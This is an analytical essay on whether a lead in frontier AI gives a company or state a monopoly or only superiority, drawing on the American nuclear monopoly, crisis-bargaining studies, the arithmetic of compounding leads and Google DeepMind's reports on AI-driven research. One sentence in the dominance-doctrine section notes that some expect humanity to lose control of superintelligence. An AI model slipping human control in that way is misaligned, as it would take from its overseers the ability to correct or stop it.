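# Whether a Frontier AI Lead Amounts to Monopoly or Only Superiority

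## What monopoly, superiority and a capability lead mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Whoever has the best model holds a capability lead, which is the gap between that model and the best rival model. Analysts measure the gap in time (the rival needs eight months to catch up) or in performance (the leader's model finds software flaws that the rival's model misses). They disagree about how much it matters. Some compare it to the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s, others to an ordinary military advantage, such as having better aircraft than an opponent's.

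A company or a state might train a model that can do something no rival's model can do, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks faster than any human team. Its rivals may have a model as good within months. The disagreement is about what the leader can do in those months, or with what it builds during them, that the rivals cannot counter.

### The terms

A side has a monopoly when it alone can field a given capability, as the United States alone could field atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. It has superiority when both sides have the capability but its own is larger or better. In 1962 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had enough to destroy American cities. Parity is rough equality, which the two arsenals reached in the 1970s. Because a monopoly depends on fielding the capability, a side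 whose AI model could in principle design a better missile defence has no monopoly on that defence until somebody builds it.

An actor can have a capability without being free to use it. Use is unilateral when the other side cannot respond with comparable or comparably harmful means, and bilateral when it can. The bombing of Hiroshima was unilateral because Japan had no such response. The use of poison gas on the Western Front became bilateral, since Germany introduced it there in 1915 to break the deadlock of the trenches and Britain was releasing its own gas within about five months.

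A monopoly does not guarantee unilateral use, because the opponent may be able to respond with a different kind of weapon. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study of escalation, considers a side that uses a class of weapon its opponent lacks. The opponent must then either leave the act unanswered or cross some other threshold, with all the risks that brings. That choice is awkward for the opponent, so the monopoly is a real advantage. But a state with no cyber weapon to match its attacker's may still have missiles. The gravest response would come from a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. Missile submarines hidden at sea, for example, can survive an attack that destroys every base on land.

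Escalation dominance is the ability to do better than an opponent at every level to which a conflict might rise, so that the opponent gains nothing by escalating. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who set out the idea in 1965, required only "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder" (quoted in Morgan 2012, *Dancing with the Bear*). The ladder is his image for the steps from a crisis up to all-out nuclear war. By his definition, a side can dominate one part of the ladder, such as conventional war, and be exposed on the next. NATO came near to dominance in its 1999 air campaign against Serbia when, according to *Dangerous Thresholds*, the measures Serbia took and the developments it hoped for failed, one after another, to weaken the alliance's resolve.

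A decisive strategic advantage is much larger. Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for the position of an actor whose technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis). Nobody has ever held one. A state would qualify if it could disable every rival's nuclear forces and AI programme and keep both disabled. The power to destroy is not enough, and the advantage required depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might no longer suffice today.

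Later writers have tightened Bostrom's definition. Bostrom treated the advantage as separate from the willingness to use it. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, counts an actor as having the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive advantage, which gives an actor a negligible chance of failing, from what Delaney calls an overwhelming advantage, where the actor would also lose almost nothing in succeeding. The difference is large when the opponent has nuclear weapons, since a state could be sure of winning a war and still lose several cities in it.

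### Whose lead it is

Talk of "the lead" in AI conflates three comparisons: between companies, between countries, and between a developer's unreleased model and everything the public can use. Suppose American company A is six months ahead of American company B, which is one month ahead of the best Chinese developer. The United States then leads China by seven months, but only while its government can use A's model. If A refuses access, or its model proves unsafe to deploy, the usable national lead drops to one month.

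Now suppose A also has a newer model that it has shown to nobody. Its lead over every public model grows by however much better the new model is, but its lead over its rivals may not grow as much, because they may also be holding back models. A comparison of public models can therefore overstate or understate A's lead over its rivals.

A company's lead is not yet a state's. The company has the model and decides who may use it, but it has no army, no missiles and no means of retaliating if a foreign government attacks its data centres. The state has armed forces but may lack the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In listing who might misuse powerful AI to seize power, he writes that AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

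A dispute in the United States in late 2025 and early 2026 showed how far a government may lack control over the AI it uses. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts how Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while using its model, Claude, to support military operations in Iran. Money helps to explain the company's position. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal observes that both the capability to build new models and the understanding of their weaknesses are mainly in the companies' laboratories.

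In China, by contrast, the policy of military-civil fusion moves technology from firms to the armed forces. The firms' interests do not always match the state's, but the Communist Party is in command, so a Chinese company's lead would probably become a national one with less argument. The American gap between company and state could also close quickly in a crisis. Delaney expects Washington to take a more active part in AI development if a rival starts attacking it. Until then, an estimate of America's lead mostly reflects what its companies have built rather than what its government could do with it.

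### The claim that a lead could decide everything

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gives the boldest account of what a short lead could achieve. It draws on the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could be as decisive, because automated researchers would compress decades of military technology into those years. He thinks such a lead would probably also let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire.

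Aschenbrenner's most repeated statement, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", applies only to a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Without such an explosion, his claim is about a lead of years. Even that claim depends on each year of AI lead producing something like a decade of lead in weapons that a military has actually built and learned to use. The Gulf War can illustrate only the conventional half of the argument, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

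Amodei's language is more moderate, at least on the surface. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer other countries a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot). The passage, which Mateusz quotes at length, allows that the coalition's advantage might be temporary. Yet the aim is for adversaries to give up competing, which is a lot to expect from superiority alone. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) goes further and says that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Aschenbrenner's extreme case requires a lead of only months.

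*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine. On this view, automated AI research will turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. The leader will then use that lead to build weapons and defences that give it a decisive strategic advantage, and will neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built. People who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence reject that assumption, though they accept most of the forecast about how fast AI will advance. A third camp expects AI to replace much human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

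Delaney argues that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, so the United States would not gain supremacy by reaching it one week before China. In Delaney's view, "the gap in capabilities is what counts", and China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its systems stay nearly as good. Pimpale reaches a similar view by considering how fast current methods improve AI systems. If systems take months or years to go from human level to far beyond it, several projects will probably be making that transition at once, and none will be far ahead of the others.

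The two positions are closer than they look, since Delaney grants that a small lead could widen fast once AI automates AI research. They differ on how fast progress would be at the time. If capability, by some measure, doubles every year, a rival following the leader's path six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two months, a rival still six months behind has one eighth. Amodei worries about this kind of "runaway advantage", and adds that countermeasures will work only for a side with comparably powerful AI. The arithmetic is only an illustration, and eight times the capability on some test need not mean eight times the military power, because factories, field trials and soldiers' training do not speed up merely because research does.

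There is also a wide middle ground between a decisive advantage and none. Mateusz describes a United States whose AI gives it bargaining power, or assures it of eventual victory in a major war but with sizeable losses, and which still cannot impose its will without sacrificing more than it would accept. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which a far stronger America failed. Afghanistan and Iraq are mixed examples, because American forces toppled both governments within weeks but failed in what followed. Both still support the narrower point that a country can be much stronger than its opponent without being able to dictate the future.

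As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Amodei regards Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI is now a tool of strategic importance to nations, because of the cybersecurity risks it revealed. In the terms used here, the public models give the United States superiority. An unreleased model might give its developer a monopoly of some particular capability for a while, but nobody can establish that from public evidence. Neither case comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition.

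### Four conditions for unilateral use

For a lead to give its holder something it can use and its rivals cannot answer, four things have to be true together.

1. The leader converts the model into a working military, cyber or economic capability before a rival matches the model. A rival with a comparable model can start on countermeasures, though it too needs time to build them.
2. The rival has no effective way to retaliate, with AI or without it. A second-strike force that survives is enough to break this condition, however far behind its owner is in AI.
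3. The leader has good grounds for confidence in both of these before it acts. A government that is in fact safe from retaliation, but cannot tell that it is, has to reckon with the same losses as one that is not.
4. The rival does not interfere while the lead is still incomplete, whether by stealing the model, sabotaging the project or threatening war over it.

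## What nuclear monopoly and superiority gave the United States

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It then had superiority for roughly two decades. No other state has held so long a lead in a weapon of comparable power. American leaders gained less from either period than one might expect from the size of the lead, though historians and political scientists still disagree about how much less.

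### A monopoly with few bombs

The figures below combine declassified American totals with Western estimates of the Soviet stockpile.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | about 120 |
| 1962 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | about 8,300 |

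Early totals for the American stockpile count sets of components, so they overstate how many bombs the country could have used. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that the United States had fewer than a dozen uranium and plutonium cores in 1946, and that President Truman was visibly shaken when he learned the true state of the stockpile a year later. Planners thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The armed forces lacked the teams to assemble the few they had. In the spring of 1947 there were parts for perhaps seven bombs, none of them complete.

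The ability to deliver the bombs was also limited. A bomb of the Nagasaki type weighed about five tons and took about 39 men two days to assemble. In early 1948 the Air Force had about thirty B-29 bombers that could carry one, all in a single group in New Mexico. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, sent his crews on a mock attack against Dayton, Ohio. By his own account, not one aircraft finished the mission as briefed. By the middle of 1950, after the monopoly had ended, more than 260 aircraft could deliver the bomb.

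American war planners accordingly had modest expectations of bombing. The historian David Holloway describes an atomic air offensive as the central element of American strategy for a war with the Soviet Union. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee to assess how well such an offensive would work, and in May 1949 it reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The committee expected the attacks to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but it thought the Red Army would still be able to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. It still favoured using the bomb early, since nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. The Joint Chiefs then included in Offtackle, their emergency war plan, the assumption that bombing alone would not win the war.

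Even before it had a bomb, the Soviet Union could counter the American nuclear threat because its army could take Western Europe, and American planners doubted that they could stop it.

### Berlin, and what the monopoly secured

On 24 June 1948, while the United States was the only atomic power, the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman chose to supply the city by air instead of sending an armed convoy, and in July he sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. The deployment looked like an atomic threat, but none of the aircraft had the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. That month Truman also refused to give the military custody of the atomic stockpile, telling his advisers that the bomb was no ordinary weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

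Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. The Western powers stayed in Berlin and went on to create a West German state. Officials in Washington concluded that restraint combined with a show of atomic resolve had worked, and they applied that lesson in later crises. The evidence for their conclusion is thin. Fear of the bomb may be one reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft, but fear of any war with the United States would also explain it. The airlift also succeeded beyond most expectations, so Stalin had less and less to gain by continuing the blockade.

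The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or the Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. It also did not keep Mao's forces from gaining the upper hand in the Chinese civil war. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to give up its bombs in stages once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. Stalin also went ahead with his own bomb, making it a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima.

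The monopoly probably did reassure West European governments, which faced a much larger Soviet army and joined the United States in NATO in April 1949. It may also have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one. Both benefits helped keep things as they were. The United States had far less success using the bomb to change what the Soviet Union was already doing.

### Why there was no preventive war

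Some Americans wanted to use force before the United States lost its lead. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Calls for preventive war grew after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly said that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later the Air Force suspended the commandant of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

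Up to 1948, a lack of means is enough to explain why the United States did not disarm or conquer the Soviet Union. With 13 bombs and thirty suitable aircraft, it could not have done either, whatever its president wanted. But it lacked the means partly by choice. Washington had demobilised its army and let much of the wartime bomb-making organisation break up, which a government set on exploiting its monopoly would hardly have done.

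NSC 68, the 1950 review of American strategy that Truman ordered after the Soviet atomic test, rejected preventive war on both practical and moral grounds. It judged that an atomic attack would not force the Kremlin to surrender and would leave Soviet forces able to overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that an unprovoked attack would be repugnant to many Americans and, even if the United States won, would make it harder to build a decent international order.

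The years 1953 and 1954 are a better test of willingness, because the United States then had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and far better means of delivering them. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately provoking a war while the advantage lasted. President Eisenhower had wondered in writing, in September 1953, whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. He turned the idea down, partly because of what victory would bring, and American policy formally ruled out preventive war in late 1954. He told a group of officers that victory would leave a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or food, and asked what the civilised world would do about it. Soviet bombers could also have devastated America's European allies, so there were still limits on what the United States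 could do. But by then much of the restraint came from leaders who saw no purpose in such a war.

### Superiority as a wasting asset

The United States set out to get ahead again after the Soviet atomic explosion of August 1949 ended its monopoly. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, traces the "pressure for the superweapon" that followed and led, within five months, to Truman's decision of 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority, through six doctrines from the "atomic blitz" of 1948–53 to the countervailing strategy of the 1980s. The stockpile peaked in 1967, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* puts total production by 2013 at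 about 66,500 weapons.

American officials thought differently about their nuclear lead when they expected it to shrink. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, showed this from declassified documents in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), which covers 1949 to 1954. In NSC 68, officials estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack, and they treated that year as the point of greatest danger. Trachtenberg finds that preventive-war thinking was widespread inside the government, well beyond a few outspoken generals. Yet fear of losing the lead did not make policy bolder at first. In late 1950, with the army stretched in Korea and rearmament only beginning, officials felt too weak to risk a general war and avoided provoking one. They became more willing to escalate in 1952 and 1953, after the build-up had given them a large advantage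 that they expected to lose again.

Trachtenberg's argument explains the timing of American policy well, but it is harder to show that the nuclear advantage produced results. Eisenhower's officials believed that hints of atomic attack had ended the Korean War in July 1953. But Stalin had died that March, and his successors had their own reasons for wanting to end the war.

It is also hard to tell how much nuclear superiority helped the United States in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and it was installing shorter-range missiles in Cuba partly to make up for that. Khrushchev withdrew them. Supporters of nuclear superiority see his withdrawal as a weaker power giving way, and during the crisis the Joint Chiefs argued that the American advantage in general war allowed the United States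 to act boldly. Six of Kennedy's senior officials, including Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, wrote twenty years later that nuclear superiority was not a critical factor, because a nuclear war would already have been a catastrophe for both sides. They credited American conventional strength in the Caribbean.

In an earlier study of the crisis, Trachtenberg took a position between these. He found little evidence that superiority had emboldened Kennedy's advisers, but more evidence that inferiority had made Moscow cautious. The American victory also came with concessions, since Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Despite its superiority, the United States had less control than it believed. According to a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the news outlet Minval published in Russian translation, Washington drew up plans to invade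 Cuba without understanding how large the Soviet nuclear presence there was, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

### Two studies, two answers

A single crisis can be explained in too many ways, so political scientists have looked for statistical patterns across many. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) summarises the case for superiority: the weaker side knows it would fare worse in a nuclear war, so it has more reason to back down before the crisis reaches that point. Kroenig (2013) tests this idea statistically in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. His theory starts from brinkmanship, in which each side raises the shared risk of nuclear war until one gives in. He argues that the side with the larger arsenal has less to lose, so it can accept more risk.

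Kroenig studied twenty crises between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the standoffs between India and Pakistan. He divided them into 52 observations, each of one state facing one opponent. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and as winning if it achieved its basic goals. Superior states won significantly more often, even after allowing for other differences between the two sides.

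Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same issue of the same journal. They studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is a demand, backed by the threat of force, that the target change what it is doing or give something up. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied without a serious fight. Threats from nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats from other states, and nuclear superiority over the target did not help. They argue that a threat works best when the challenger could seize the thing in dispute or carry out the punishment without much harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are bad for both purposes.

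Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Kroenig counts a state as winning whether it holds its ground or extracts a concession, so his measure mixes deterrence with coercion. Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at coercion, which is harder. A nuclear arsenal could easily help a state keep what it has but do little to help it take something new, and the monopoly years seem to fit that pattern. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are more directly relevant to monopoly than Kroenig's, since many of their targets had no nuclear weapons, while both sides in Kroenig's crises had them.

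Kroenig's 52 observations come from 26 pairs of states, each counted once from either side, and several pairs belong to the same crisis. If three pairs came out differently, the superior side's success rate would move by more than eleven percentage points. Superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates across his twenty crises, according to *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann's reply to his criticisms on the blog Duck of Minerva. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that having forces able to survive an attack mattered more than having a larger arsenal. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases, because the answer changes with the statistical model.

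The trouble with the threat data is that most of the threats have little to do with nuclear weapons. Reiter, one of the reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, notes that Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book rests on only 19 overt nuclear threats. The roundtable compares the rest to a traffic officer directing cars, whose holstered gun probably has nothing to do with why drivers obey. Sechser and Fuhrmann partly answer this in *Standoffs*, a chapter of that book, which finds that leaders often pass up chances to use their arsenals as leverage even when the alternative is political defeat. If nuclear weapons were so effective for coercion, leaders would presumably use them that way more often.

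A deeper objection applies to both studies. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that neither side of the debate takes proper account of strategic selection, meaning that states choose which confrontations to enter. Suppose a weaker state has ten disputes with a stronger one and cares deeply about only two. It quietly concedes the other eight, which never become crises. In the two that do, it is as determined as its opponent and wins about half the time. A researcher who looks only at crises will find that superiority made no difference, although it settled eight of the ten disputes. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), concludes that the outcome of such a crisis usually depends on what the two sides learn about each other's determination during it, so nobody can predict the outcome from the size of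 the arsenals.

Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald add, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), that nuclear crises work differently depending on how strong the incentive to strike first is and how well leaders can control escalation. Results averaged over these crises will change with the choice of cases and coding. The count cannot settle whether superiority helps somewhat, but on either reading superior states lost often enough to make it hard to believe that superiority reliably gets its holder what it wants.

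### How far the comparison reaches

By 2026 the nuclear comparison was common in AI policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites the congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI and the energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Foreign Policy* that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than electricity, because both brought systemic risks, early brinkmanship and unprepared institutions. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses the arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for AI arms control. The United States had nuclear superiority in those years but no longer a monopoly, so they resemble the present position of the United States and China more closely than 1945 does.

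Much of the dispute over the nuclear analogy concerns regulation, such as whether AI needs an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and a narrower part bears on the value of a lead. The temporary nature of the lead does carry over. Just before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it, so Washington had overestimated how long its monopoly would last by about four years. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects leads in military technology generally to be temporary, because rivals copy an advantage or find a way to offset it. The novelty also carries over. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likens the possible arrival of superintelligence to the way the bomb forced strategists to rethink what armed forces were for.

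The differences between nuclear weapons and AI are large, and they do not all support the same conclusion. Governments built the bomb and kept control of it, whereas a lead in AI belongs first to a company, which mostly makes it harder for a state to exploit. Gibbons compares the heads of the AI companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, except that the harm from a released model comes later, through the people who use it.

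A more important difference is that AI models are easy to copy. The Romanian outlet Digi24, summarizing the *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that anyone can copy, transfer and adapt an AI model, whereas inspectors can track and count nuclear material. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to build the reactors and produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a trained model can run it as soon as he has the computers. Easy copying also spares the leader the shortage of bombs that Truman faced in 1947, because a company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies within days, up to the limit of its chips. A monopoly in AI could therefore be shorter than the atomic one but much more usable while it lasts.

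AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear comparison conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. The leader in AI can use it for research, espionage or industry without doing anything as drastic as destroying a city, so the revulsion that restrained Truman and Eisenhower may not restrain their successors. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for the failure of nuclear threats also applies less well to AI, because their evidence concerns weapons too destructive to use, and an AI lead might produce other kinds. A capability that let its owner take control of a rival's networks with little harm to the owner would meet both of their conditions for an effective threat.

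However, the leader in AI may find it harder to convince other governments of its power. Hiroshima showed every government what the bomb could do. The Modern War Institute expects no such moment for AI, because general-purpose technologies have usually taken years or decades to spread through an economy, and a state's ability to absorb them has often mattered more than inventing them.

Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects more generally that such comparisons comfort people because they already know how the story ended. The world survived the nuclear arms race, so an AI race sounds survivable too. The objection applies equally to optimists about an American lead, who know that the United States eventually won the Cold War. That victory came more than forty years after the country lost its nuclear monopoly and about two decades after it lost its superiority.

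## How a capability lead becomes a usable advantage

A better AI model changes what an army or navy can do only after people use it for research, turn the results into a design, test the design, manufacture it, deliver it to military units and work out how to fight with it. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others, and the slowest steps largely determine how long the leader waits for a usable advantage.

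### From a better model to a fielded system

AI helps research most where a computer can check the result. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) gives mathematical proof as the clearest case and reports that most advances relevant to national security have so far been in cybersecurity. Researchers can check a hacking program by running it against a test computer, but a new sonar takes longer to evaluate because engineers have to test it at sea.

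AI can also propose and simulate thousands of design variants in the time a team would need for a few, although the accuracy of a simulation depends on the measurements behind it. The designs worth having may change too. RAND researchers expect cheap uncrewed systems to gain a cost advantage over the most sophisticated aircraft and weapons for some purposes, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. To exploit this, a leader would need to build systems its factories do not make today.

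In testing, AI can rule out bad designs before anyone builds them and analyse a day's trial data overnight. But the trials still need firing ranges, aircraft and suitable weather, and engineers have to repeat some after each failure.

Production is usually the longest step for large hardware. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress at today's pace. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expect at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper uses the example to show how badly military planning could fall behind. But anyone who wanted to hunt submarines with the new science would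 also have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean. Software avoids this delay because its owner can copy a finished program onto thousands of machines in hours.

Fielding means getting the system to the people who will use it. American military software needs a security approval called an Authorization to Operate. *Outpaced* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that this process remains a major barrier to speed despite decades of reform. The Pentagon now wants the armed forces to integrate commercial AI models within thirty days of their public release, according to Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute. Even then, a ship without a connection can't use a model that runs well in a Virginia data centre until engineers have adapted it to the ship's own computers.

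The last step is doctrine, the way a force organises itself and fights. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) describes Blitzkrieg as a new way of organising vehicles and radios. France had at least as many tanks as Germany in 1940 and still lost in six weeks. AI can simulate thousands of battles to suggest better tactics, but officers then have to rehearse those tactics with real units, and some will resist any that make their own branch less important.

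Suppose a new weapon takes ten years: two for research, one for design, two for testing, three for production, and two for fielding and training. If AI makes research and design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls to 7.3 years. Even if research and design were instant, the weapon would still take seven. The numbers are invented, but in any process with slow physical steps, AI has to shorten those steps too to save a lot of time.

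### The arithmetic of a lead

The value of a lead in time depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that the leader's capability, by some measure, starts at 1 and multiplies by *k* each year, and that a follower moves along the same path *L* years behind. After *t* years, the leader's capability is *k*^*t* and the follower's is *k*^(*t* − *L*), so the ratio between them is *k*^*L*.

| Yearly growth in capability (*k*) | Ratio at a three-month lag | Ratio at a six-month lag | Ratio at a one-year lag |
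|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

While *k* and *L* both stay the same, so does the ratio, and the leader gains nothing further by being first.

Proponents of the automated research argument say that *k* will change once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, they also expect AI to ease physical limits, for example by designing faster chips and speeding up their production.

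A simple model shows how the gap could then keep widening. The leader starts with a capability of 1 and the follower with 0.8, a ratio of 1.25. Each side's yearly growth rate equals its current capability *a*, so a better system also improves faster (d*a*/d*t* = *a*²). After *t* years, the leader has 1/(1 − *t*) and the follower has 0.8/(1 − 0.8*t*). After six months they have 2 and 1.33, a ratio of 1.5. After about eleven months they have 10 and 2.9, and four days before the end of the year they have 100 and 3.8. The ratio grows without limit as *t* approaches 1.

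The follower reaches every level exactly three months after the leader did, so it never falls further behind in time. But the gap in capability widens, because each three-month period brings more progress than the last. A steady measured lag is therefore weak evidence that the follower is keeping up in capability.

No real system becomes infinitely capable within a year, and the result depends entirely on how capability affects the rate of improvement. If improvements get harder to find, so that each side adds only one unit a year however good its AI is, the same 25 per cent lead shrinks to about 4 per cent after four years. The model also leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader. *What's wrong with calling it an 'AI race'?*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint, points out that self-improvement gives a lasting lead only if the gains compound faster than they leak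 to others and also escape diminishing returns.

### Google's two accounts of its own progress

Google DeepMind gave conflicting evidence on this question in October 2026, when it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) alongside its new flagship model. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the main finding was that the laboratory saw no significant overall speed-up in its AI research and rated the risk of one as low for now. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of its production code, but people still had to edit about 88 per cent of code changes. They also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs went wrong.

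The laboratory also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more investment and computing power.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of the laboratory in August, gave the *Financial Times* a different account. He said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' capabilities, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called it a major factor. He gave no figure for how much it contributed, as the Hong Kong site unwire.hk notes in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026).

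The two accounts are hard to reconcile for Argon, whose gains the October report attributes to money and chips. They may be compatible for the laboratory as a whole, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon and AI could have contributed more to those. A speed-up that is "not significant" may also still be real. The index was rising about 30 per cent faster than before, and a few months of data may be too few to distinguish a change of that size from noise. Google had reasons to like both accounts, since a finding of no speed-up supports a decision to release a model, while talk of self-improvement helps persuade investors that the company has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

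Even if the whole 30 per cent were real, it would be far from a runaway lead. Suppose that index points measure capability on a logarithmic scale, so that a steady rise means steady multiplication. A developer that had been tripling its capability each year would instead multiply it by about 4.2, and its capability would go from 1.7 to 2.0 times that of a rival six months behind. The October figures also describe an early stage. The share of code changes that Google's staff handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September, and researchers at the three leading American laboratories told the consultancy Gladstone AI that they expected full self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months.

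### The window for unilateral use

A ratio of capability, however large, does not tell the leader how long it can act alone. For that it has to compare two periods. The replication lag is the time before a rival matches the leader's model, and the conversion time is how long the leader needs to turn that model into something fielded. The window for unilateral use is the first minus the second:

window = replication lag − conversion time

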